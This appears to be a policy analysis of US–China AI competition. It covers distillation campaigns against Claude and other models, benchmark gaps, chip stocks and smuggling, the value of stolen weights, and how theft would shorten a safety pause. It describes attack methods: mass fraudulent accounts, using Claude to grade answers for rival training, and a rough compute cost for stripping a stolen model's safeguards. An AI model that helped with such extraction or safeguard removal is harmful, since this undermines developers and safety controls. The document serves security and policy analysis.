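The most detailed account from a victim is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1 percent of the total.

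Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The requests concentrated on coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which let DeepSeek use Claude's grades in its own reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

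Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, though outsiders can't check it. It is much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies also accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write its internal software. This differs from distillation because the rival uses the American model to do some of its work directly.

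Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. R1 itself dates from January, before either of them. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the two American models still fall outside the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes a small model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main charge, which Anthropic supports with its own records, but they make the advisory unreliable on which model contributed what.

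After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China concluded on 20 November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings but also relied on the September advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent of it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the two Republican chairmen also complained that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers.

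Beijing has denied the distillation charge, just as it denied after the Linwei Ding sanctions that its AI progress relied on stolen secrets. It is hard to believe that no distillation took place. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese AI companies depend. Beijing could much more easily defend the claim that Chinese progress does not rest mainly on copying.

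### How much does it help?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop their models. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She also warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft, because Chinese researchers are innovative.

The agencies wrote five months after Toner and can see intelligence that she can't, but their evidence is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies want American outputs. Measuring how much those outputs matter would require comparing a Chinese model with the same model trained without them, and nobody has published such a comparison.

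Epoch AI estimates from smaller experiments that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad level of ability with several times less compute, though it calls this a weak guess. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind the Z.AI brand) combined, so a saving of that size would narrow the gap but not close it.

If a tenfold compute disadvantage puts a rival 12 months behind, a threefold saving from distillation would cut the lag to a little over six months. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that following American developers closely has roughly halved China's lag, although ChinaTalk counted every way of following them, not just distillation.

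A chip shortage would hardly prevent a company from training its model on text copied from an American one, because this takes little extra computation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, so a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, as R1 does, would need about 2.2 × 10²² calculations to train on all of them. That is about half a percent of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that R1 took to train. A shortage matters more when a company uses the American model to set or mark tasks for reinforcement learning, because its own model then has to produce a huge number of attempts. This only partly supports Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because copying on this scale also takes advanced chips.

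Chinese developers can also rebuild an American invention once they know it works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release and with little published information. Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that any of this makes up for a tenfold compute gap, partly because American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Anysphere, for example, built its main coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

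### The measured gap

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the results are a reasonable guide to China's position.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of general ability, and its page *Open-weight models* lists newer results on particular skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

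| Test | Model that trails | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model available each day | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Nine public benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 8 to 10 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | 4 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
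| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.AI | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 7 |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends on a lenient definition of catching up. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Both scores have wide margins of error, so the models may count as level. A stricter test, in which the newer model must have the higher score, gives six months, about the same as the estimates from 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk.

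The difference between public and private benchmarks is more worrying for anyone who relies on these numbers. Developers can train for public tests, on purpose or because the questions end up in their training data. The LessWrong analysis finds that this makes open-weight models look almost twice as close as they do on private tests, with much the same result for Chinese models alone. Its authors suspect that the gap in real work is larger still. Some of the difference between public and private results may instead come from testers using outside hosting companies, which sometimes run the open-weight models badly.

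The measurements also differ on the trend. In the LessWrong figures, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, after open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A few months can be a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. That would make sense, since the American agencies say Moonshot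 trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and a distilled model tends to do best on the kinds of task it has seen examples of.

Unreleased models are the biggest omission. Epoch AI can rate a model only if enough public test results exist, and it warns that leading developers don't always release their best models. Suppose the best American model on sale is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and its developer has had a stronger successor in house for three months. The real lead is then nine months, unless Chinese developers are also holding back stronger models. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private. If so, comparisons of open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is.

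### Do chips still decide who leads?

Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that the American advantage in compute is intact and that China stays close through access to American chips, by smuggling or through data centres abroad, and to American models, mainly by distillation. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off both kinds of access.

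The paper doesn't show how it gets that range, but the range fits both ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months for a China unable to follow closely and the rough calculation from the compute ratio. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition, so these outside estimates are better support for the range than the company's own claim.

Critics think the export controls have too many gaps to close. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, and countries now also compete on how quickly they adopt AI. Its main example is DeepSeek, which made a strong model cheaply through better memory management and synthetic data. But distillation produces synthetic data, so if much of DeepSeek's synthetic data came from American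 models, the example shows a gap in the controls as much as a way of doing without chips.

Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that controls can delay a rival but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It cites Chinese models' 41 percent share of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and the more than 200,000 variants that developers have made of Alibaba's Qwen models. These are good reasons to doubt that the controls will preserve American influence over the world's software. They have little bearing on the safety argument, which depends on the strongest American model staying some months ahead of the strongest Chinese one, regardless of downloads. The article accepts that controls "may buy time", which is the benefit the safety argument relies on.

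The critics are right that the controls leak, and the measured gap of about half a year already reflects those leaks. It is uncertain whether closing the leaks would double the gap. Detection and legal penalties might stop much distillation, but nobody can stop a competent researcher from learning that a new method works. Toner also warned that an effort aimed only at distillation could take resources from defending against other threats, and companies broadly treat weights as the asset they most need to protect.

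### What a theft would add

Stealing a model gains China the difference between that model and the best one it would otherwise have. With a gap of about six months, stealing an American model on the day it goes on sale moves China forward by about six months at most. Chinese developers can also start distilling the model from that day. Three months later, the same theft would gain China perhaps three months. Each of these figures would be a few months larger if the gap were measured on the private benchmarks.

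A model that only its developer can use is worth more to a thief than a released one, because outsiders can't prompt it and so can't distil it. If the developer planned to release it in four months, stealing it today gives China those four months in addition to the usual six.

Keeping one model off the market doesn't help much if a competitor sells a similar one. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. The House committees cite an unnamed American developer's finding that by September the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete software exploits at a comparable level. Zhipu could not have distilled Mythos Preview on a large scale. But AISI had seen a similar jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by the middle of the year. Stealing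 Mythos Preview in April would therefore have given China this one skill about five months earlier, which is about the same gain as from stealing a model on sale.

If the United States closed the other leaks, weight theft would become more damaging. With a US lead of 12 to 24 months, a single stolen model could move China forward by a year or two instead of half a year. Beijing would also have more reason to steal one, since it would have fewer other ways to catch up.

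## What can a thief with fewer chips do with a stolen model?

A state that steals the best American model can match its test scores as soon as it gets the model running. What else the state can do depends on its chips, because it needs them to run copies of the model, train it further, and run the experiments that lead to a better one.

### What still takes chips

Running a single copy of a model takes little hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that it takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with thousands for a popular model that serves thousands of users. Each copy, meaning one set of chips with the weights loaded, can work on many tasks at once, so a country can run many more AI agents than copies.

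Changing the model's behaviour also takes little computing power. Suppose the stolen model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and the thief trains it on a billion tokens of new material to remove its safeguards. At six calculations per parameter per token, that takes 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and 35 of them running at a fifth of that speed would finish in a day. Teaching the model hard new skills through reinforcement learning takes far more computing power.

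The experiments probably need the most compute of the three. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the same scenario as Dean's security forecast, describes a leading company that has automated its research by the end of 2027. Running a million copies of its AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, takes 6 percent of the company's compute, while the experiments take about 35 percent. These are guesses about a future company, but if the proportions are roughly right, a thief who copied the AI researchers would run short of chips for their experiments long before running short of chips for the researchers themselves.

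### Getting the model to run

The thief also needs the model's architecture, software to serve it, and chips it fits on. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study of weight security, says a thief can't always work out the architecture from the weights. But a hacker who can copy terabytes of weights can probably also copy the tiny file of code that describes the architecture.

Serving software splits the model across many chips and keeps them all in use. Engineers write much of it for particular chips, so a stolen version may not run on the thief's chips. Anthropic, for example, gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Both companies design their own AI chips, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says are practically nonexistent in China. A thief there might have to rewrite much of the software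 for other hardware. Chinese developers already serve very large models of their own, so this would probably delay them rather than stop them.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious hardware for a Chinese thief who can't get enough Nvidia chips. The Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 16 of them to hold its weights, and more to store working data for the tasks it is running. Huawei also sells a system that links 384 Ascends, which together have about 49 terabytes of memory, enough for a much larger model.

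Speed is more of a problem, because the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token of an answer. Sixteen 910Cs can together read about 51 terabytes a second, so if the model needs its whole two-terabyte file for each token, they can write at most about 25 tokens a second of any one answer. Many models need only part of the file for each token and run faster. The thief can also speed up a copy by spreading it over more chips, but that leaves fewer chips for other copies.

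Half of the Ascend chips that Huawei is making in 2026 are 950PRs, a newer type that reads its memory only half as fast as the 910C. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked kind that leading AI chips use. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR mainly for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed, and is saving the scarce fast memory for another version that generates the answers.

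Chinese chips also have worse software. In an analysis of why China isn't about to overtake the West on compute, Epoch AI describes the software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for some years. Running a finished model is easier than training one. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to be used for some training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If it is true, Ascend-class hardware is good enough for all three of the thief's jobs, and the main question is how much of it there is.

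### How big is the compute gap?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or about 3.1 American chips for every Chinese one. The American chips are also better. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. If every American chip had this threefold advantage, American companies could run about nine copies of a model (3.1 × 3) for each copy China could run.

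A ninefold advantage is too high for the chips in that projection. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 2.7 million of China's chips as Nvidia products modified for the Chinese market and only 1.9 million as Ascends. If the Nvidia chips perform as well as the average American chip and each Ascend performs a third as well, the advantage falls from nine to about four. Many of the American chips are also older or weaker than the B200.

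Most of the modified Nvidia chips are H20s, which have only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power, so treating them as equals overstates their power. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, which is what a thief with a finished model needs.

The projection also put China's total too high. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, two modified chips that Nvidia sold until late 2023, but ChinaTalk later estimated that Chinese customers had bought about 240,000. CSIS also expected 1.9 million Ascends, but ChinaTalk found about 1.25 million. However, CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

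ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate includes both. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic speed and puts China's total at 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total was about 20 million, so there was roughly six times as much computing power outside China as inside it. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of China's AI industry also got 2.8 million, and the two compared their work only afterwards. The colleague acknowledges in a ChinaTalk article that this method involves more guesswork and that both numbers could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

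Other estimates range more widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to work out where chips ended up. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, gave a higher ratio in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a summer 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Estimate | Outside China | China | Approximate ratio | Smuggled and rented chips |
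|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, projection for end of 2025 | 14.3 million chips in the US | 4.6 million chips | 3 | Neither |
| RAND, May 2025 | 77% in the US | 12% | 6 from its chart, 10 in its text | Not specified |
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% at five US companies | Just over 5% | 14 | Neither |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 17 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | 6 | Both |
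| Epoch AI, by location, since 2022 | 72% in the US | About 10% | 7 | Chips abroad count where they are |
| Schneider in the CFR podcast, summer 2026 | Rest of the world | Not given | 10 to 12 | Rented chips, at least |

Schneider said that ChinaTalk had done the calculations, but its published estimate implies a ratio of about six. The difference may be because he was talking about chip production as well as access to chips, and China's share of new production is smaller than its share of existing chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million, about 26 times as many.

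None of these ratios exactly measures capacity to run copies of a model, which is what a thief needs. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, the chips inside China would be equivalent to about 3.1 million H100s instead of 1.8 million. But the newest American chips are also better at inference than their arithmetic capacity alone would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The ratio for running copies is probably between four and 12, and nine is a reasonable middle figure even though the calculation that produced it was flawed.

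### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk divides China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents into about 460,000 bought legally from abroad, 450,000 smuggled, 900,000 made in China and just over a million rented in other countries.

The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers approached the number from two sides. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then scaled the sum up for cases nobody has caught. Separately, they multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the volume each might sell. The first method gave 530,000 and the second 700,000. (The combined figure is not simply halfway between them because both distributions have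 long upper tails.)

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about a quarter. Publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that total comes from one case, in which prosecutors accuse people at the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China.

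Most known schemes are tiny by comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, and sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch AI counts those chips as 126 H100-equivalents. One more case on the scale of the Supermicro charges would therefore matter more than a thousand like the Tampa case.

Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. According to a summary on Epoch AI's geopolitics page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as one of three routes through which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

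For someone running a stolen model, smuggled chips are better than rented ones. Many are recent Nvidia chips, and once they are in China, no American company can see what they are used for. Nvidia wouldn't repair them, but that matters most for a large training run, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. If a few chips fail in a data centre that only runs copies of the model, the other copies keep running.

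*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. But to use them, a thief would have to load the stolen weights onto machines that belong to someone else, often an American company or one that depends on American suppliers. An intelligence service is unlikely to take that risk with its most valuable theft. The million rented H100-equivalents can still help indirectly, because Chinese companies can run their ordinary work on them and free up chips at home. The new American rule on remote access may reduce even this indirect help.

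About 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China by ChinaTalk's numbers, or 2 million if Epoch AI is right about smuggling. That stock could quickly grow by about a third if Beijing lets in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong this autumn, since an H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the American licensing rule could permit up to a million H200s. A CFR article on Huawei's chip deficit warned that selling China three million would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

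### One project against several companies

National totals exaggerate the model owner's advantage over a thief, because no American developer has all the American chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had over a million. Other chips belong to rival developers, or to companies that use them for purposes such as advertising and cloud services.

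If China put every chip it has at home into one project, that project would have slightly more computing power than OpenAI had then. China won't do that, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have to shut down most of their AI services. With a third of the chips, the project would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI would have just under three times as much. The gap in usable compute would be smaller, because OpenAI has to use part of its compute to serve customers and a secret project would have no customers.

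A CSIS paper argues that the comparison that matters is between individual developers, so China needs enough chips in one place for one of its developers to match the Americans. The paper says China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips. It expects concentrating chips this way to stop working once a single training run takes millions of them, which it thinks could happen by 2030.

China has so far built on a smaller scale with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, 7 percent as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

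A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't have to put all the chips in one building. Each copy needs a few dozen chips with fast links between them, but the copies barely need to communicate with one another, so they can be spread across a hundred small data centres. Training a large successor is much harder to divide this way, so pooling chips across the country helps a thief most with running the stolen model and least with training a better one.

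In an emergency, the government could also pool American companies' chips, which would return the ratio to roughly the national figures. But the companies would have to share their weights and secrets, and thieves would then have more places to steal them from.

### A few copies or millions?

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, August 2024), Nevo described the compute for inference as negligible next to the cost of producing the weights. He said that running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, while training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million. Nine months later, RAND's commentary on the compute gap argued nearly the opposite. It suggested thinking of AI systems as virtual employees and said the number a country can employ depends directly on its compute.

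Both arguments hold at Nevo's price of $5 per million tokens. If an AI agent produces a million tokens a day, fifty agents cost $250 a day, which a small government office could afford. Ten million agents cost $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year, more than 200 times what GPT-4 cost to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise cites a report that developers use about four times as much compute for inference as for training.

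Some of the most dangerous uses take only a few copies. The attackers who broke into Taiwanese government systems in July used at most eight agents. A stronger model could search one chosen target's software for flaws. If one copy fits on a few dozen chips, the 400 that went through Tampa could run about ten copies. A weapons programme would take even less computing, because it needs answers to only a few thousand hard questions. If the model adds anything to what the state's own experts know, a chip shortage won't prevent the state from using it.

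Nevo also pointed out that stolen models keep their value for such uses, because a model that can help someone do something terrible still can after its developer releases a better one. So although a shortage of chips and the arrival of newer models limit what a thief gains economically, they do little to limit this kind of harm.

Large-scale hacking is a mixed case. Having nine times as many copies of the model helps a defender most where the company that writes the software can also update it quickly, and least in hospitals or power stations that run old programs. The attacker can choose where to look and needs only one flaw that the defender missed.

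Chips matter most when a country's gain depends on having more AI workers than its rival. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models.

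A tenth of that would be 3 to 17 million agents. Even 4 percent would be 1.3 to 7 million. China could therefore run millions of agents on a stolen model if it gave up most other uses of its chips. Those agents might be enough for a very large research programme, but they would be too few to spread the model through the Chinese economy as widely as American companies could spread it through the American economy. RAND compares this to a manufacturer with one production line, which can still make a flagship product but can't supply the mass market.

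AI research falls between these cases. Developing the next model doesn't take a national workforce, and a pooled Chinese project might be able to run as many copies of the stolen model as it could usefully employ as researchers. But their experiments need the same chips, and a project with a third of OpenAI's compute can run only about a third as many experiments of the same size. The copies could make up some of the difference by choosing better experiments, though nobody has published evidence on how much.

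In the podcast, Schneider accepted that a rival can steal weights and copy training methods, and said that over the long term the country that can use more AI will gain more. He called this a ten-year assessment. A government planning a six-month safety pause has to worry about a shorter period, when a few thousand copies of a stolen model in the right places could matter more than a small advantage in economic growth.

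The amount of compute that each task needs could also change. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that securing the weights becomes less important if developers improve their systems mainly by using more compute for each answer. A thief with few chips would then get the model's best performance on only a few tasks. That would somewhat limit the thief's ability to run an economy of AI workers, but it would offer very little protection against hacking or weapons development, because a state could put a thousand chips on one important problem. If developers instead use the extra compute during training, the weights will contain much of the benefit, and the thief will get it too.

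A thief can also get more work out of scarce chips by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one. This is easier with the weights than through a company's public service, where the company can limit the number of questions or close the account. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models or billions on efficient open models. The smaller model would lose some of the original's broad knowledge, as DeepSeek's did, but it could handle routine programming or sort through intercepted messages, leaving the full model for work that needs it.

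## Would theft erase the time that a chip lead buys for safety?

Stealing a model shrinks the lead immediately, but the leader still has more chips than the thief and can pull ahead again. The time left for safety work depends largely on how soon after the theft the leader wants to use it. A short calculation with made-up but plausible numbers illustrates why.

### The lead after a theft

Suppose a follower steals a model that is g months behind the leader's best, including models the leader uses only in-house, and needs d months to put it to use. The leader advances another d months in that time, so the gap is g + d months when the follower starts using the model. Let L be the gap there would have been on that day without the theft.

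From then on, the follower progresses at a fraction r of the leader's speed. The gap grows by 1 − r months every month, and after T months it is:

g + d + (1 − r)T

Without the theft it would have been L + (1 − r)T.

If L = 6, which is close to the measured gap, and g = 1, d = 1 and r = 0.5, the theft cuts the gap from six months to two. A year later the gap is eight months, compared with 12 without the theft. The leader regains its six-month lead eight months after the theft, but the follower stays four months closer than it would otherwise have been.

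Each month of delay in using the stolen model preserves as much of the leader's advantage as each month of the model's age. If the thief has to rewrite software for Chinese chips, and this raises d from one month to four, the gap falls only to five months and the follower gains just one month from the theft.

The value of r is the hardest to estimate. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to put about 10 percent of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. If speed were proportional to compute, r would be between 0.5 and 0.67. Doubling the chips probably doesn't double the speed, so r could be higher. It could also be lower, because Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese-owned share of compute is only about 5 percent and falling, though that estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

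The recent record suggests a much higher r. If r had been 0.5 since the start of 2025, the gap would have grown by nearly a year, and the tests show no increase close to that. Chinese developers have almost kept pace, partly by copying. In the formula r is fixed, but a follower that is further behind has more to copy and probably moves faster.

Suppose instead that the follower keeps pace when it is six months behind, but would progress at only half the leader's speed if it were level. Without a theft, the gap stays at six months. If a theft cuts it to two months, the leader slowly regains the lost time, and the gap grows to about four and a half months after a year and approaches six after that.

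### How long the leader could pause

A leader that stops completely loses r months of its lead every month, so the follower catches up after gap ÷ r months. If r is 0.5, that takes 12 months if there has been no theft and four months if one has just happened. The table shows how both times change with r.

| r | Gap a year later, no theft | Gap a year later, with theft | Longest pause, no theft | Longest pause just after theft |
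|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 months | 11 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 5 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |

The theft cuts the gap from six months to two, which removes two thirds of the possible pause in every row. If the follower speeds up when it has more to copy, as in the version above, the leader could pause for about eight months without a theft and about three and a half after one.

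The leader can also wait for its lead to recover before pausing. If r is 0.5, a six-month pause requires a three-month lead, which the leader regains two months after the follower starts using the stolen model. A one-year pause, the low end of what Amodei asked for in September, requires a six-month lead, which the leader regains after eight months. If r is 0.75, the wait is ten months for a six-month pause and more than two years for a one-year pause.

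Theft mainly threatens plans that involve stopping. A leader that only slows down is less exposed. If r is 0.5 and the leader also drops to half speed, the gap stays the same, whether it is six months or two. Much safety work requires less of a slowdown than that. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates, short of a pause, would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means the leader moves 2 percent slower, the gap still grows by 0.48 months every month instead of 0.5.

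### Theft during a pause

A pause gives a thief more time to steal the leader's newest model, and no newer model replaces it in the meantime. During a pause g is zero, and d no longer adds to the gap because the leader isn't advancing. Once the follower has the stolen model running, it has caught up completely.

Suppose the leader starts a six-month pause with a six-month lead, and r is 0.5. Without theft, the leader still has a three-month lead when the pause ends. But suppose a thief takes the leader's best model at the end of the third month, and the follower has it running a month later. The follower then draws level four months into the pause and is one month ahead when it ends. Because the leader has more chips, it would catch up after about two months at full speed.

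An undetected theft just before the pause has the same result. The leader believes it can wait 12 months, but it can wait only four. If the leader discovers the theft, it can at least restart at once, but it loses the rest of the time it wanted for safety work.

The follower may have a lower r during a pause because it has no new American models to learn from, but that helps the leader only if nobody steals the leader's newest model.

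### When the stolen model speeds up research

A model that helps with AI research changes r, the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's, as well as the gap. Suppose r is 0.5 and the leader then builds an in-house model that doubles its own speed. r falls to 0.25. If the follower steals the model and doubles its speed too, r returns to 0.5.

Suppose the gap before the theft was six months at the leader's new speed. The leader could have paused for 24 months before the theft and can pause for four after it. The same theft therefore shortens its possible pause by 20 months, compared with eight when the model had no effect on research.

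A thief short of chips for experiments probably wouldn't get the full benefit. If it sped up by 50 percent instead of doubling, r would be 0.375 and the leader could pause for a little over five months, still far less than 24.

When research speeds up, the leader also makes more progress each month. Dean expects a lead in AI that accelerates research to compound. A follower may therefore fall further behind in ability while the gap in months stays the same.

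### How AI 2027 plays it out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that Dean's forecast accompanies, describes such a theft and what comes after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and present it as one of many possible futures. The leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional.

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. China's leadership decides not to take the current model, Agent-1, and to wait for a better one, though that may be harder to reach. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, but China steals it in February.

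The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. The thieves use an employee's credentials to get into about 25 servers, each of which leaks about 4 percent of the file. An AI system that monitors traffic detects unusual activity and alerts the company, but China gets the weights anyway. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do no serious damage.

By August DeepCent is two months behind. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent has tested the stolen model, deployed it and trained it further, but DeepCent still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

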